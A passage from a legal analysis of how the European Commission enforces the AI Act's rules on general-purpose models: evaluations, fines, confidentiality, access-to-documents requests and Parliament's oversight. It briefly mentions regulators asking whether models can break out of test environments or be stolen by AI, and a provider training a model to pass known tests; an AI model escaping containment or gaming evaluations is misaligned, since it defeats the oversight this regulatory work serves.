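As a last step, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to take a requested measure, or refuses access to a model. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Act requires it to inform the AI Board of fines "as appropriate". Under the EU treaties, a decision addressed to one company takes effect when the Commission notifies that company, so a fine can be binding without anyone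 else seeing the decision.

| Step | Legal basis | Whom the Commission must inform or consult | What the public knew by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Article 91 | The provider | The topics, the approximate number of recipients and two names |
| Structured dialogue | Articles 91(2), 92(7) and 93(2) | The provider | Nothing about any particular dialogue |
| Commission evaluation | Article 92 | The AI Board, and the provider if the Commission needs access | Plans for test environments, but no results |
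| Requested measures | Article 93(1) | The provider | None known |
| Binding commitments | Article 93(3) | The provider | None known |
| Opening of proceedings | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5 | Not specified | A press report that the Commission planned to open them |
| Preliminary findings | Article 101(2) | The provider | None known |
| Closing without a fine | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 6 | The complaining company, if a complaint started the case | None known |
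| Fine | Article 101 | The provider, and the AI Board "as appropriate" | None known |

### How a Commission evaluation would work

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

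Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission can ask for much more access than a paying customer has. This includes internal access, source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with it. The access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the deadline, and the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The provider must remove technical constraints that materially impede the tests.

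Before an evaluation, the AI Office mostly holds documents about a model. An evaluation could give officials or their experts access to the model itself, including its weights. They could test it on the provider's own computers without receiving a copy.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the testers' questions might learn which dangerous abilities they were looking for and train the next version to pass. But without logs, the provider has no record of its own to check the results against, so if it disagreed with a finding, it would depend on the documents the Commission disclosed to it.

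The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must protect sensitive information as Article 78 of the Act and Article 339 of the Treaty require, and the Commission can dismiss them if they do not keep adequate safeguards. METR could publish its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but an expert who tested a model for the Commission would in practice need the Commission's agreement before publishing a similar account.

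Outsiders may learn the experts' identities more easily than their findings. Experts appointed for an evaluation must make the same declaration of interest as members of the Scientific Panel. According to a recital to the panel's founding regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the panel's declarations should be public. The 2026 regulation does not specify whether this also applies to the appointed experts.

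The Commission can choose experts through an open call or a public tender, or appoint members of the panel directly. An open call would at least show what kind of testing the AI Office has in mind. For example, the Commission has mentioned a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part covering the safety and security of AI agents.

### Who can read the file

A provider that receives preliminary findings has the right to see the evidence against it. The Commission's file may contain other companies' secrets, so the implementing regulation gives the provider redacted versions of the documents mentioned in the findings. It also lets a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the whole file unredacted.

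These advisers may not work for the accused provider or show it what they have read, and they may use the documents only for that case and related proceedings. If an adviser takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, both the adviser and the provider must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers. This arrangement lets the provider defend itself without seeing a competitor's plans. It doesn't give the public access, so anyone outside the case has to use the EU's general rules on access to documents.

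### Marking secrets in a decision

Article 9 of the regulation allows the Commission to require a company to identify business secrets in the documents it supplied, justify each claim, provide a non-confidential version and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company does not do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it gives the company a week to object. It can then adopt a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least a week later.

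This is close to the procedure that Margoni and King wanted to borrow from competition law, and it supplies much of what Article 78 lacks. But it mainly covers proceedings that the Commission has formally opened. It does not clearly cover a Model Report that a signatory submits in the ordinary way and that never becomes evidence in a case.

The wording of Article 9(1) also helps to resolve the older argument about whether everything a provider submits is secret. The article bars the Commission from disclosing documents "in so far as" they contain business secrets or other confidential information. The drafters would have had no reason to include "in so far as" if they believed that Article 78 already barred all disclosure.

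Article 9(3) also allows the Commission to set a deadline for companies to identify any part of "a Commission decision" that they consider secret. This suggests that the Commission expects other people to read its decisions, since a company would not need to identify secrets in a decision that only it would read.

The most natural reason for the Commission to ask for a redacted version of a whole decision is to publish it, as happens in competition cases, from which the regulation seems to borrow much of its procedure. The Commission might instead want to share it with a company whose complaint started the case, or with another provider's lawyers. But it has other ways to deal with such readers, since it can bind advisers to terms of disclosure, and Article 78 already binds the AI Board to confidentiality.

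Even so, Article 9(3) does not require the Commission to publish. The Commission "may" set the deadline, and no other article of the regulation mentions publication. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, so a court would be unlikely to read a general duty to publish into a rule about deadlines. The provision shows that the Commission prepared to publish redacted decisions, but the Commission remains free not to.

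### What neighbouring laws require

Other EU digital laws state explicitly what must be published. Article 80 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its decisions on interim measures, binding commitments, breaches and penalties, but does not list requests for information. The Commission must state the names of the parties, the main content of the decision and any penalties, while respecting confidential information (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*).

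The Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the largest platforms deal with competitors and business users, goes further. Article 44, in Prighter's *Chapter 6 (Art. 44 - 54)*, lists the decisions the Commission must publish, including decisions to open proceedings under Article 20.

A provider could argue that legislators deliberately left such a clause out of the AI Act's rules on models, since they wrote these clauses elsewhere. The July 2026 amendments strengthen that argument because the publication duty they added covers only decisions on AI systems. The Office would have to publish a decision about a developer's chatbot, but not necessarily one about the model inside it.

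That difference is hard to defend as policy, and it may be an accident, since legislators wrote the rules on models two years before they added the one on systems. The lack of a duty to publish does not prevent the Commission from publishing. It already publishes redacted decisions about platforms, so it has the staff and procedures to do the same for AI models.

An explicit duty to publish does not guarantee quick publication either. On 7 December 2025, Peers (2025), in *The Digital Service's Act Main Character*, analysed the Commission's first DSA fine against X, Elon Musk's social network. The Commission did not publish the 181-page decision until months after it had leaked through a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*.

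### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers over models in late August 2026, but sources disagree about the exact day. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the information requests. The same day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen as saying the Commission first used the powers that week. A law-firm note on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday three days after the spokesman's confirmation.

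This leaves only Monday to Wednesday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives Monday 24 August. Mätzler founded Prighter, which represents AI providers in the EU, so he has probably seen a request. The 24th is the best estimate, and Mondaq's date is almost certainly a mistake.

The requests covered two subjects, the first of which was safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told the Scientific Panel in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments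 they cannot break out of.

The second subject was copyright and training data. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

Officials said there were more than 30 recipients, in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak's report applies this figure to all the requests, but Euractiv applies it only to the copyright questions, which suggests that a smaller group received the safety questions. Mätzler supports that reading, writing that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions under Article 55. The Commission has not published the size of this group. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was reviewing the replies.

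The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 requires model providers to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. The AI Act's rules on systems do let a company decline a "simple" request, as Mondaq explains, but Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying.

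On 26 August Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. A wire report on the Swiss financial site cash.ch also noted that the Commission did not name any company at first.

On 14 October, Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests, while Virkkunen described the requests in a speech in Dublin without naming any recipients. Constantin relayed the Euronews report but noted that her outlet had not independently verified it. In November, Virkkunen spoke publicly about the Commission's new questions to both companies.

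Euronews reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. If that is right, this judgement is the closest thing to a published assessment of a named company's submissions, although it reached the public through the press. Finding the documents insufficient doesn't show that either company's safeguards were poor.

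Whether a company received safety questions is weak evidence about its conduct. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. A company without a request may therefore have been unusually cooperative, or the Commission may not have reached it yet. A request also does not establish a breach. The Commission does not seem to have published the text of any request or reply.

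### Plans to test models

The Commission intends to test models itself as well as read what companies write about them. In September the German trade site etailment, citing Heise, reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but would not discuss particular model versions or their availability in the EU. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler.

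Staff numbers will limit how much the AI Office can test. In June 2026, Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 people also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and assess the replies to the August requests, so the Office will probably need outside experts for any large evaluation.

On 27 November the AI Office also invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data, internal logs and incident records, and how they could get advance notice of new training methods.

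The Office's questions about publication are more detailed than anything in Articles 91 to 101. It asks whether evaluators should have the right to publish the terms of their engagement, the access the company granted and refused, and their methods, findings and evidence. It also asks on what grounds and for how long a company could redact or delay a report, and whether readers should be told if the missing material affects the conclusions.

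An evaluator with such rights could tell the public much more than an expert appointed by the Commission, who is already bound by secrecy. Readers could learn, for instance, that a company had refused access to its internal logs, a refusal that a favourable summary of results might otherwise hide. But the questions are only illustrative, the workshop will not itself create rights, and companies will want a say in the answers. The AI Office will compile the proposals it receives and share the document with the selected participants, but it does not commit in the call to publishing it.

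### What the Commission had published by December

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any evaluation results, notice of opening proceedings or decision about a general-purpose AI model under these articles. Bloomberg's December report described formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic only as planned.

The Commission had probably not yet fined a provider in secret. It was still reviewing replies in October, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered its later questions only in late November. Before fining a provider, it must send preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond.

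A secret evaluation is more plausible, because the AI Office can investigate systemic risks without first finding a company's answers insufficient. But it was still building its test environments in September, and the company concerned would have known about any request for access. In urgent cases, the Commission can also take interim measures before opening proceedings, keeping a model off the market on the basis of an apparent infringement. Such a measure might go unnoticed if it delayed an unannounced model, though a ban on a well-known one would be hard to hide.

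The Scientific Panel has disclosed equally little. Its special meeting on 9 October covered the recent incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's page on the panel lists these topics but no conclusions, and panel members have signed declarations of confidentiality.

### Secrecy during an investigation and publication afterwards

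There are good reasons to keep an open investigation mostly secret. The security questions of August 2026 ask how companies stop people from stealing their models, and publishing candid answers would help thieves. A provider that knew which tests were coming could prepare its model for them, which is presumably why the Commission can have logging switched off. Naming a company also encourages readers to assume wrongdoing before the company has seen the evidence or had a chance to reply.

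These reasons justify keeping a file's contents confidential much more than they justify hiding its existence. Once the Commission has decided to open proceedings, the provider will normally know, so announcing them reveals little. The Digital Markets Act already requires such announcements. An announcement does some harm to a company's reputation, but so do anonymous leaks, which are harder for the company to answer.

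Officials also comment on open cases. In September, according to etailment, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The public could not check the basis for this, and no provider could respond to a specific claim. If officials are going to criticise companies, a short notice of what they are investigating would be fairer.

There is much less reason for secrecy after an investigation, because the provider has had its hearing and has usually had time to fix the weakness. The Commission can publish a test's result without its questions, and *Bank Austria* suggests that a company cannot claim a protected interest in hiding the details of its own offence. Other providers would also learn from a published decision how the Commission interprets terms that the Act leaves vague, including what counts as a serious incident.

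Publication matters most for binding commitments. The Commission can reopen a case if a provider breaks its promises, but with 40 people working on safety it will not notice every breach. Researchers, employees and companies that build on the model could help spot them, but only if they know what the provider promised. Some providers might offer less if their commitments were public, but the DSA requires publication of platforms' commitments despite that risk.

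The Commission should also publish its decisions to close cases, with its reasons. If it closed an investigation into a powerful company without explanation, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had cleared the company or officials had given in to pressure. Publishing the reasons would also help a company that journalists had already named as a suspect.

Cases are harder when publication stays dangerous. If a test showed that a model with openly available weights could help someone make a biological weapon, the provider could not fix every copy, and a detailed report would tell people which model to download. The Commission would be right to withhold the details for a long time. Publishing a favourable result is less risky, but companies might advertise it as official approval even though it shows only that testers did not find a problem.

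The Commission could meet most of these concerns by publishing a brief notice after each evaluation. The notice would name the model, the kind of risk and the general outcome, and explain any omissions. Article 78 would allow this as long as the notice harmed none of the interests that the article protects. Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation requires such a notice.

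## Getting documents by request, through Parliament or in court

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in a member state, a right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. Applicants do not have to give a reason. The AI Act does not exempt what providers submit, so anyone with this right can apply for a Model Report or a serious-incident report. Whether the Commission releases the report depends on the regulation's exceptions and on whether officials must read the document before refusing.

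### From application to court

The European Commission (2024) set out the procedure in detailed rules for its departments. An applicant writes to the Commission or uses its online portal, and the department concerned has 15 working days to reply. It can take another 15 working days if the request is complex or bulky, which a request for a Model Report could well be.

Because the provider wrote the report, the AI Office would normally ask the provider whether it objects to the release and give it at least five working days to answer. The Office can skip this step if it clearly has to refuse the request, or if the provider has already published the document. The provider can delay a release but cannot veto it. If the Office decides to release a report against the provider's wishes, it must notify the provider and wait ten working days, during which the provider can ask the General Court, the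 EU's lower court, to suspend the release.

An applicant who is refused all or part of a document has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, which asks the Commission to reconsider. The Commission's Secretary-General decides on it with the agreement of the Legal Service, so the AI Office does not review its own refusal. After a second refusal, the applicant can sue in the General Court within two months or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. A complaint does not extend the deadline for suing, so an applicant who waits for the Ombudsman's findings usually loses the chance to go to court.

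The Commission refuses requests that would require it to create a new document, such as a compilation of information from several others. It also treats a question such as "how many incident reports did you receive?" as a request for information, which the regulation does not cover. Asking for the incident reports themselves is better. Even a refusal could show what the Commission holds, because it must normally list the documents by category in enough detail for the applicant to contest its decision. When a lawyer for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, asked for internal papers on the company's designation under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission refused but disclosed that it had 15 documents in three categories, according to the *Judgment of the General Court* (2026).

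The Commission must also hold the document, and under its 2024 rules a document from outside counts only once officials have registered it. Signatories to the Code give the AI Office access to a Model Report, but not necessarily a copy. If staff only read a report on a company's server, the Commission could argue that it has nothing to release. Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, has challenged the registration rule in court, Agence Europe reported.

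### What the Commission can withhold

Five exceptions could matter for material about AI models.

| Exception in Regulation 1049/2001 | What it could cover | Can a public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public security, Article 4(1) | Test questions about biological weapons; weaknesses in the protection of model weights | No |
| Commercial interests, Article 4(2) | Development plans; new training techniques | Yes |
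| Court proceedings and legal advice, Article 4(2) | Commission papers on a decision that a provider is contesting | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits, Article 4(2) | Evidence in an open case; tests that the AI Office plans to run | Yes |
| Decision-making, Article 4(3) | The AI Office's own assessment of a Model Report before it decides what to do | Yes |

The exception for commercial interests raises largely the same dispute as trade secrets under Article 78. The exception for decision-making fits the Office's internal notes better than the company's report. While a decision is pending, this second exception applies only if disclosure would *seriously* undermine the decision-making process.

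Officials must check each passage against the exceptions and release whatever they don't cover. Someone who requests a Model Report might receive the account of how the model should behave, the scores the company had already published and a general description of the safeguards. Officials would almost certainly withhold the plans for the next six months and the samples from dangerous tests.

### Refusing without reading the document

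The Commission must normally examine the content of each document before refusing access. For some kinds of file, the EU courts allow it to presume instead that disclosure would do harm. Most of the law on this "general presumption of non-disclosure" comes from competition cases.

In *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), a German glassmaker wanted documents from state-aid cases, in which the Commission checks whether a government has unlawfully subsidised a company. Only the government concerned has a right to see the file in such a case. The Court of Justice reasoned that this restriction would be pointless if anyone could obtain the file under Regulation 1049/2001. It applied similar reasoning to merger files in *Agrofert* (2012) and to cartel files in *EnBW* (2014), where an energy company wanted evidence for a damages claim.

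According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, in all the procedures with a recognised presumption, outsiders have no right to see the file and the Commission owes the companies or governments involved a duty of confidentiality.

Applicants can rebut the presumption, as the EU General Court confirmed for state-aid files in *Huhtamaki Holding Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). They must show that the presumption does not cover a particular document or that a public interest outweighs it, which is difficult without having seen the document. Critics at EU Law Analysis (2025) argue that the presumption lets the Commission keep a large part of its key activities out of public view.

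The Commission's 2024 rules extend the presumption to files under the Digital Markets Act, the DSA "and comparable administrative procedures". They do not name the AI Act, but the Commission would probably consider it comparable. The campaign group Privacy International objects in *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* that the Commission cited no court ruling for extending the presumption to the two digital laws.

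The General Court could have decided the point for the Digital Markets Act in the ByteDance case, but it instead upheld the refusal because ByteDance was already suing over its designation. Like De Capitani, the environmental group ClientEarth has gone to court over the 2024 rules, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

### The medicines cases

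On 22 January 2020 the Court of Justice decided two cases about the European Medicines Agency, *PTC Therapeutics* and *MSD Animal Health Innovation*. The agency had received requests for reports that companies had submitted to get their products approved. One was a clinical study of a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the others were toxicology tests of a veterinary medicine. The agency decided to release the reports with some passages removed.

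The companies argued that a general presumption protected the reports as a whole. The Court rejected this, holding that an institution may rely on such a presumption but is never required to, and may examine the document instead. A company that objects to disclosure must explain specifically how disclosure would harm it, and a general claim that the report is valuable is not enough.

The AI Office could rely on these rulings to release an edited Model Report over a provider's objection. They are less useful to applicants challenging a refusal, because they allow a regulator to examine a document but do not require it to. Applicants would find more support in the General Court's earlier rulings in the same cases, in 2018, which held that no general presumption of confidentiality covered such reports.

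The drug case also shows how long a company can hold up a release. The agency decided in November 2015 to release the documents, but the courts suspended that decision during the litigation, which lasted more than four years.

### The dispute over X's risk assessment

The closest precedent for requesting a Model Report concerns the social network X. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, send the Commission a report and later publish it with sensitive passages removed. On 26 September 2023, twelve days after the Commission received X's first report, a journalist asked for a copy.

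The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests. The journalist filed a confirmatory application the next day, and the Commission took more than seven months to reject it. By then it had opened an investigation into X, so it also cited the exception for investigations and relied on a general presumption against disclosure.

In its defence, the European Commission compared DSA investigations to competition cases. It has similar powers in both, and only the parties may see the file. It also argued that releasing the report early would deprive X of its right to remove confidential passages before publication. If X did not answer a consultation, officials would have to judge which passages were sensitive, and X might sue.

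The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not persuaded, according to her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026). The DSA obliges platforms to publish these reports whether or not an investigation is under way, so X could not expect the whole report to stay secret. She noted that the Commission's reasoning about consultations would mean it could never release a document that someone else had written. She found maladministration and recommended that officials examine the report, including the passages X had blacked out in the version it published in November 2024.

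The Commission declined, and the Ombudsman confirmed her finding and closed the case on 7 May 2026. Her findings are not legally binding (MLex, *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law*, 2026). After more than two and a half years, the journalist had only the version that X had chosen to publish.

### A Model Report when there is no investigation

If someone requested the Model Report of a company that the Commission is not investigating, the Commission would probably argue, as it did about X, that the report became part of a compliance file when it arrived. It could add that there is a stronger case for keeping a Model Report secret than there was for X's assessment. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the DSA's duty to publish, while the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. Clinical reports also differ, because EU medicines law already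 makes public a good deal of information about approved drugs.

The Commission can also argue that disclosure would damage cooperation, and this argument is stronger here than it was for X. The Ombudsman doubted it in that case because the DSA obliges platforms to provide information and the Commission can fine them. But companies sign the Code voluntarily, and one whose report became public might withdraw its signature. The Commission could still demand information under Article 91 of the AI Act, but it would have to know what to ask for.

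Even so, the medicines cases fit better. State-aid, merger and cartel cases each have a file on a particular matter, a final decision and a rule about who may see the file. A routine Model Report belongs to no such procedure, and the 2026 implementing regulation gives companies access to the file only in proceedings that may end in a fine. The report is much more like a clinical study, because in both cases a company gives a regulator evidence about the safety of its own product under prescribed headings, and an official can separate the sensitive parts from the rest.

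Supervision alone does not seem to justify a presumption either. The European Ombudsman's guide to access rules cites case law under which the European Central Bank cannot rely on one for its supervisory work. If supervising AI models counted as an investigation, the presumption would also have no clear end point, because signatories keep updating their reports for as long as the model is on the market.

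An applicant who won this argument would get only an individual examination of the requested documents. The AI Office could still remove most of the text, but it would have to give reasons that a court could check.

### A Model Report during an investigation

The competition cases become much more relevant once the Commission opens proceedings. The provider and a few outside advisers can then see the file under strict conditions, which would be pointless if anyone could read it on request. Disclosure could also reveal what the AI Office suspects before it has finished collecting evidence. A court would probably accept a presumption against disclosing answers to information requests, test results and correspondence about the case.

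It is less clear that the presumption should cover the Model Report itself. The company wrote it before the case began and for a different purpose, and the case may concern only one part of it, such as security against theft. The Ombudsman likewise noted that the investigation of X was much narrower than the risk assessment. She also warned that successive reports cover similar topics, so one long case could keep several years of them secret. Model Reports overlap even more, because companies update them so often. However, the courts have applied the presumption to whole files in competition cases, and they might well do so here.

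The outcome of many requests could depend on timing. The Commission opened its investigation of X after the journalist had applied, then used it to justify the final refusal. In December 2026 it was reportedly planning proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, so anyone who applied for those companies' reports then could have been refused on the same ground. Under the 2024 rules, proceedings count as ongoing until the closing decision can no longer be challenged in court, which may take years.

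### Showing an overriding public interest

Applicants who face any exception other than public security or privacy can argue that the public interest in disclosure is greater. In the ByteDance case, the EU General Court explained that the applicant must identify a public interest and show precisely how releasing the requested documents would serve it. General appeals to transparency are not enough, and transparency carries less weight for administrative files than for legislation. The court also treated other companies' wish to understand the Commission's reasoning as a private interest. This could be a problem for a company that wants a Model Report because it builds products on the model.

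*The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* (Wyatt, 2019) examines how the courts interpret this test. Applicants who rely on it are unlikely to succeed.

In the X case the Commission went further and said that an interest in understanding a platform's risks is private. The Ombudsman rejected this view, which is hard to accept for a service with many millions of users. Another person who requested X's risk assessment, in AsktheEU's *X's DSA risk assessment*, compared it to health inspectors' reports on restaurants, which people read before deciding where to eat.

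An applicant for a Model Report would have a better chance with a specific claim. For example, researchers who had found that a model used in hospitals gives dangerous advice under certain conditions could argue that the report would show whether the company had tested for this. But applicants rarely know what a report contains, so they usually can't show precisely what its release would achieve.

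### What winning in court achieves

Applicants sometimes win in court. *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the General Court ruled that the Commission should have given ClientEarth documents on pesticide approvals, in a dispute that went back to 2021. But EU law gives especially strong access rights to environmental information, which a Model Report would rarely contain.

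Winning in court also does not guarantee a document, because the court annuls the refusal and the Commission then decides again. After the Commission lost the case about text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, it announced a new decision with a more detailed explanation of why it had not published the messages, Agence Europe reported. The ByteDance case took more than two years from application to judgment. By the time an applicant won a case over a Model Report, the company might have withdrawn the model, and the AI Office might have deleted its copy of the report.

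### Requests to the AI Office so far

At least one person has used AsktheEU, a website that forwards and publishes document requests, to ask the AI Office for a list of the academics and other experts who helped draft the Code. No request for a Model Report or a serious-incident report seems to have become public by December 2026.

This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The Commission publishes the documents it releases and, in principle, its decisions on confirmatory applications, but an applicant who gave up after a first refusal could easily go unnoticed. A request from autumn 2026 might still be under review.

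### Questions from Members of the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission without using Regulation 1049/2001. Article 230 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges the Commission to reply, and Parliament publishes written questions and answers. A member could ask how many Model Reports had arrived, or when OpenAI filed its report on the German wiki. Questions are especially useful for facts that no single document contains, because the Commission can refuse to compile those for an ordinary applicant.

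The Commission must answer questions from members of the European Parliament, but it can withhold secrets, and a vague answer is enough. It is unclear whether any member had asked about a particular Model Report or incident report by December 2026.

Parliament can also receive some confidential information under an agreement with the Commission. Members who read it could not make it public, but they would know which questions to ask.

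### What a provider's lawsuit could reveal

If a provider challenged a fine in court, some information would become public. The General Court publishes a notice of each new action summarising the company's arguments, normally holds its hearings in public, and publishes its judgment. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the EU's judges to cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so they would review the facts as well as the procedure. If the company denied that its safeguards were inadequate, the judgment would have to at least outline the evidence, possibly including the results of a Commission evaluation.

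The text of one decision can clarify the rules for everyone else. The Commission's decision to fine X under the DSA confirmed that researchers need no institutional affiliation to use a platform's public data, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*. The Commission also rejected X's narrow interpretation of "systemic risk", according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

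However, a lawsuit would keep some documents secret for longer. Outsiders cannot normally read the court's file, and judges can leave business secrets out of the published judgment. The Commission could meanwhile refuse requests for its own papers on the case, as it did with ByteDance, because disclosure would give the other side an advantage in court. The presumption in the 2024 rules would also last until the final appeal. If a provider paid its fine instead of suing, that period would end much sooner, but there would be no hearing or judgment, and the public would depend on what the Commission chose to publish about its decision.

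## Findings drawn from several providers' reports

A cross-provider finding is a statement that rests on information from several providers, such as a yearly count of serious incidents or a warning that three companies' models failed in the same way. Individual companies can rarely make such findings because each sees only its own reports. The public can request only documents that already exist, so the AI Office would have to compare the companies' reports and write down the result before the public could learn how many serious incidents companies have reported or which weaknesses they share.

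The AI Act does not require the Office to publish findings drawn from several providers' reports. Three parts of the Act come close to requiring this: the article on codes of practice, the rules on the Office's advisory bodies, and the schedule of official reviews.

### Monitoring the Code

Under paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024), the AI Office must aim to ensure that signatories report regularly on how they carry out their commitments and on the results, measured against key performance indicators where appropriate. If every company used the same indicators, the Office could easily combine the results. But the paragraph only sets an aim for the Office and does not mention publication.

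Article 56(6) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission and the AI Board to regularly monitor and evaluate whether signatories achieve the Code's objectives. It would be hard to do this well without comparing companies, but the only thing the paragraph requires the Commission to publish is its "assessment of the adequacy" of the Code.

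The Commission can meet its duty to publish an assessment of the Code by comparing the Code with Articles 53 and 55, as it did in August 2025. It must "assess" whether the Code covers the duties in those articles, and it must "monitor and evaluate" whether the Code achieves its objectives. The duty to publish refers to an assessment, which matches the first task. A campaigner could object that a code nobody follows is not adequate, so the published assessment must cover how companies behave.

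The amendment's other relevant changes were small. The Commission alone now has the duty to publish, which the AI Office and the Board used to share. The Commission can also no longer formally approve a code and make it valid across the EU. According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation (European Union, 2026), such approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect.

### The AI Board and the Scientific Panel

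The AI Board coordinates national authorities and shares expertise and best practices, according to the European Commission. It can advise on how the Act is working, but it has no duty to summarise what providers report. The Board's agendas, participant lists and minutes are in the Commission's register of expert groups. The minutes might include a pattern seen across companies, though probably in very general terms, because the confidentiality rules in Article 78 also apply to the Board.

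The Scientific Panel offers a more promising route to publishing such findings. The European Union's *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts* (2024) lists the panel's tasks, which include helping to develop evaluation methods and advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. Summarising providers' reports is not among them, but an opinion on evaluation methods could draw on several companies' evaluations.

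Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the panel's secretariat to publish such opinions without undue delay, unless publication would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or strategic interests of the EU. The article does not make clear whether the secretariat must then publish a redacted version or may withhold the whole opinion.

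To see confidential information, the panel member in charge of a task (the rapporteur) needs the consent of at least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, and must show that the task is impossible without the information. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission sends the provider a request for information, and only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may read the answer. In principle, these three experts could compare several companies' answers and write an opinion that the secretariat would have to publish. However, this procedure covers information that the Commission requests on the panel's behalf, and does not clearly cover Model Reports that the Office already has.

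The panel's formal alerts to the AI Office need a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members count. Article 12 does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish. Someone could argue that an alert is an "opinion" because alerting is one of the panel's tasks, but the Office would probably object that an alert may start an investigation.

Public hearings are the easiest route, because three members are enough to request one with stakeholders and its conclusions must be made public. A hearing on agents that escape from test environments could produce a published statement about several companies, though the companies would presumably say only what they were willing to see published.

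### The review reports in Article 112

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act at fixed intervals. The July 2026 amendments did not change this article. The table is based on the text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page.

| Deadline | Subject | Does Article 112 expressly require publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices | No |
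| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Lists of high-risk uses and of systems with transparency duties; the system of supervision | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office works well and has enough powers and resources | No |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Standards for energy-efficient development of general-purpose models | Yes |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk | No |
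| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it | Yes |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the Act's first years | No |

Most of these reports go to the European Parliament and the Council, so they will probably become public even without an express duty to publish them. None of them has to contain findings from providers' submissions. The reviews of high-risk uses and supervision must cover fines imposed by member states and the number of companies entering the market, but Article 112 does not require comparable figures on models. The codes of conduct in the table are separate from the Code of Practice.

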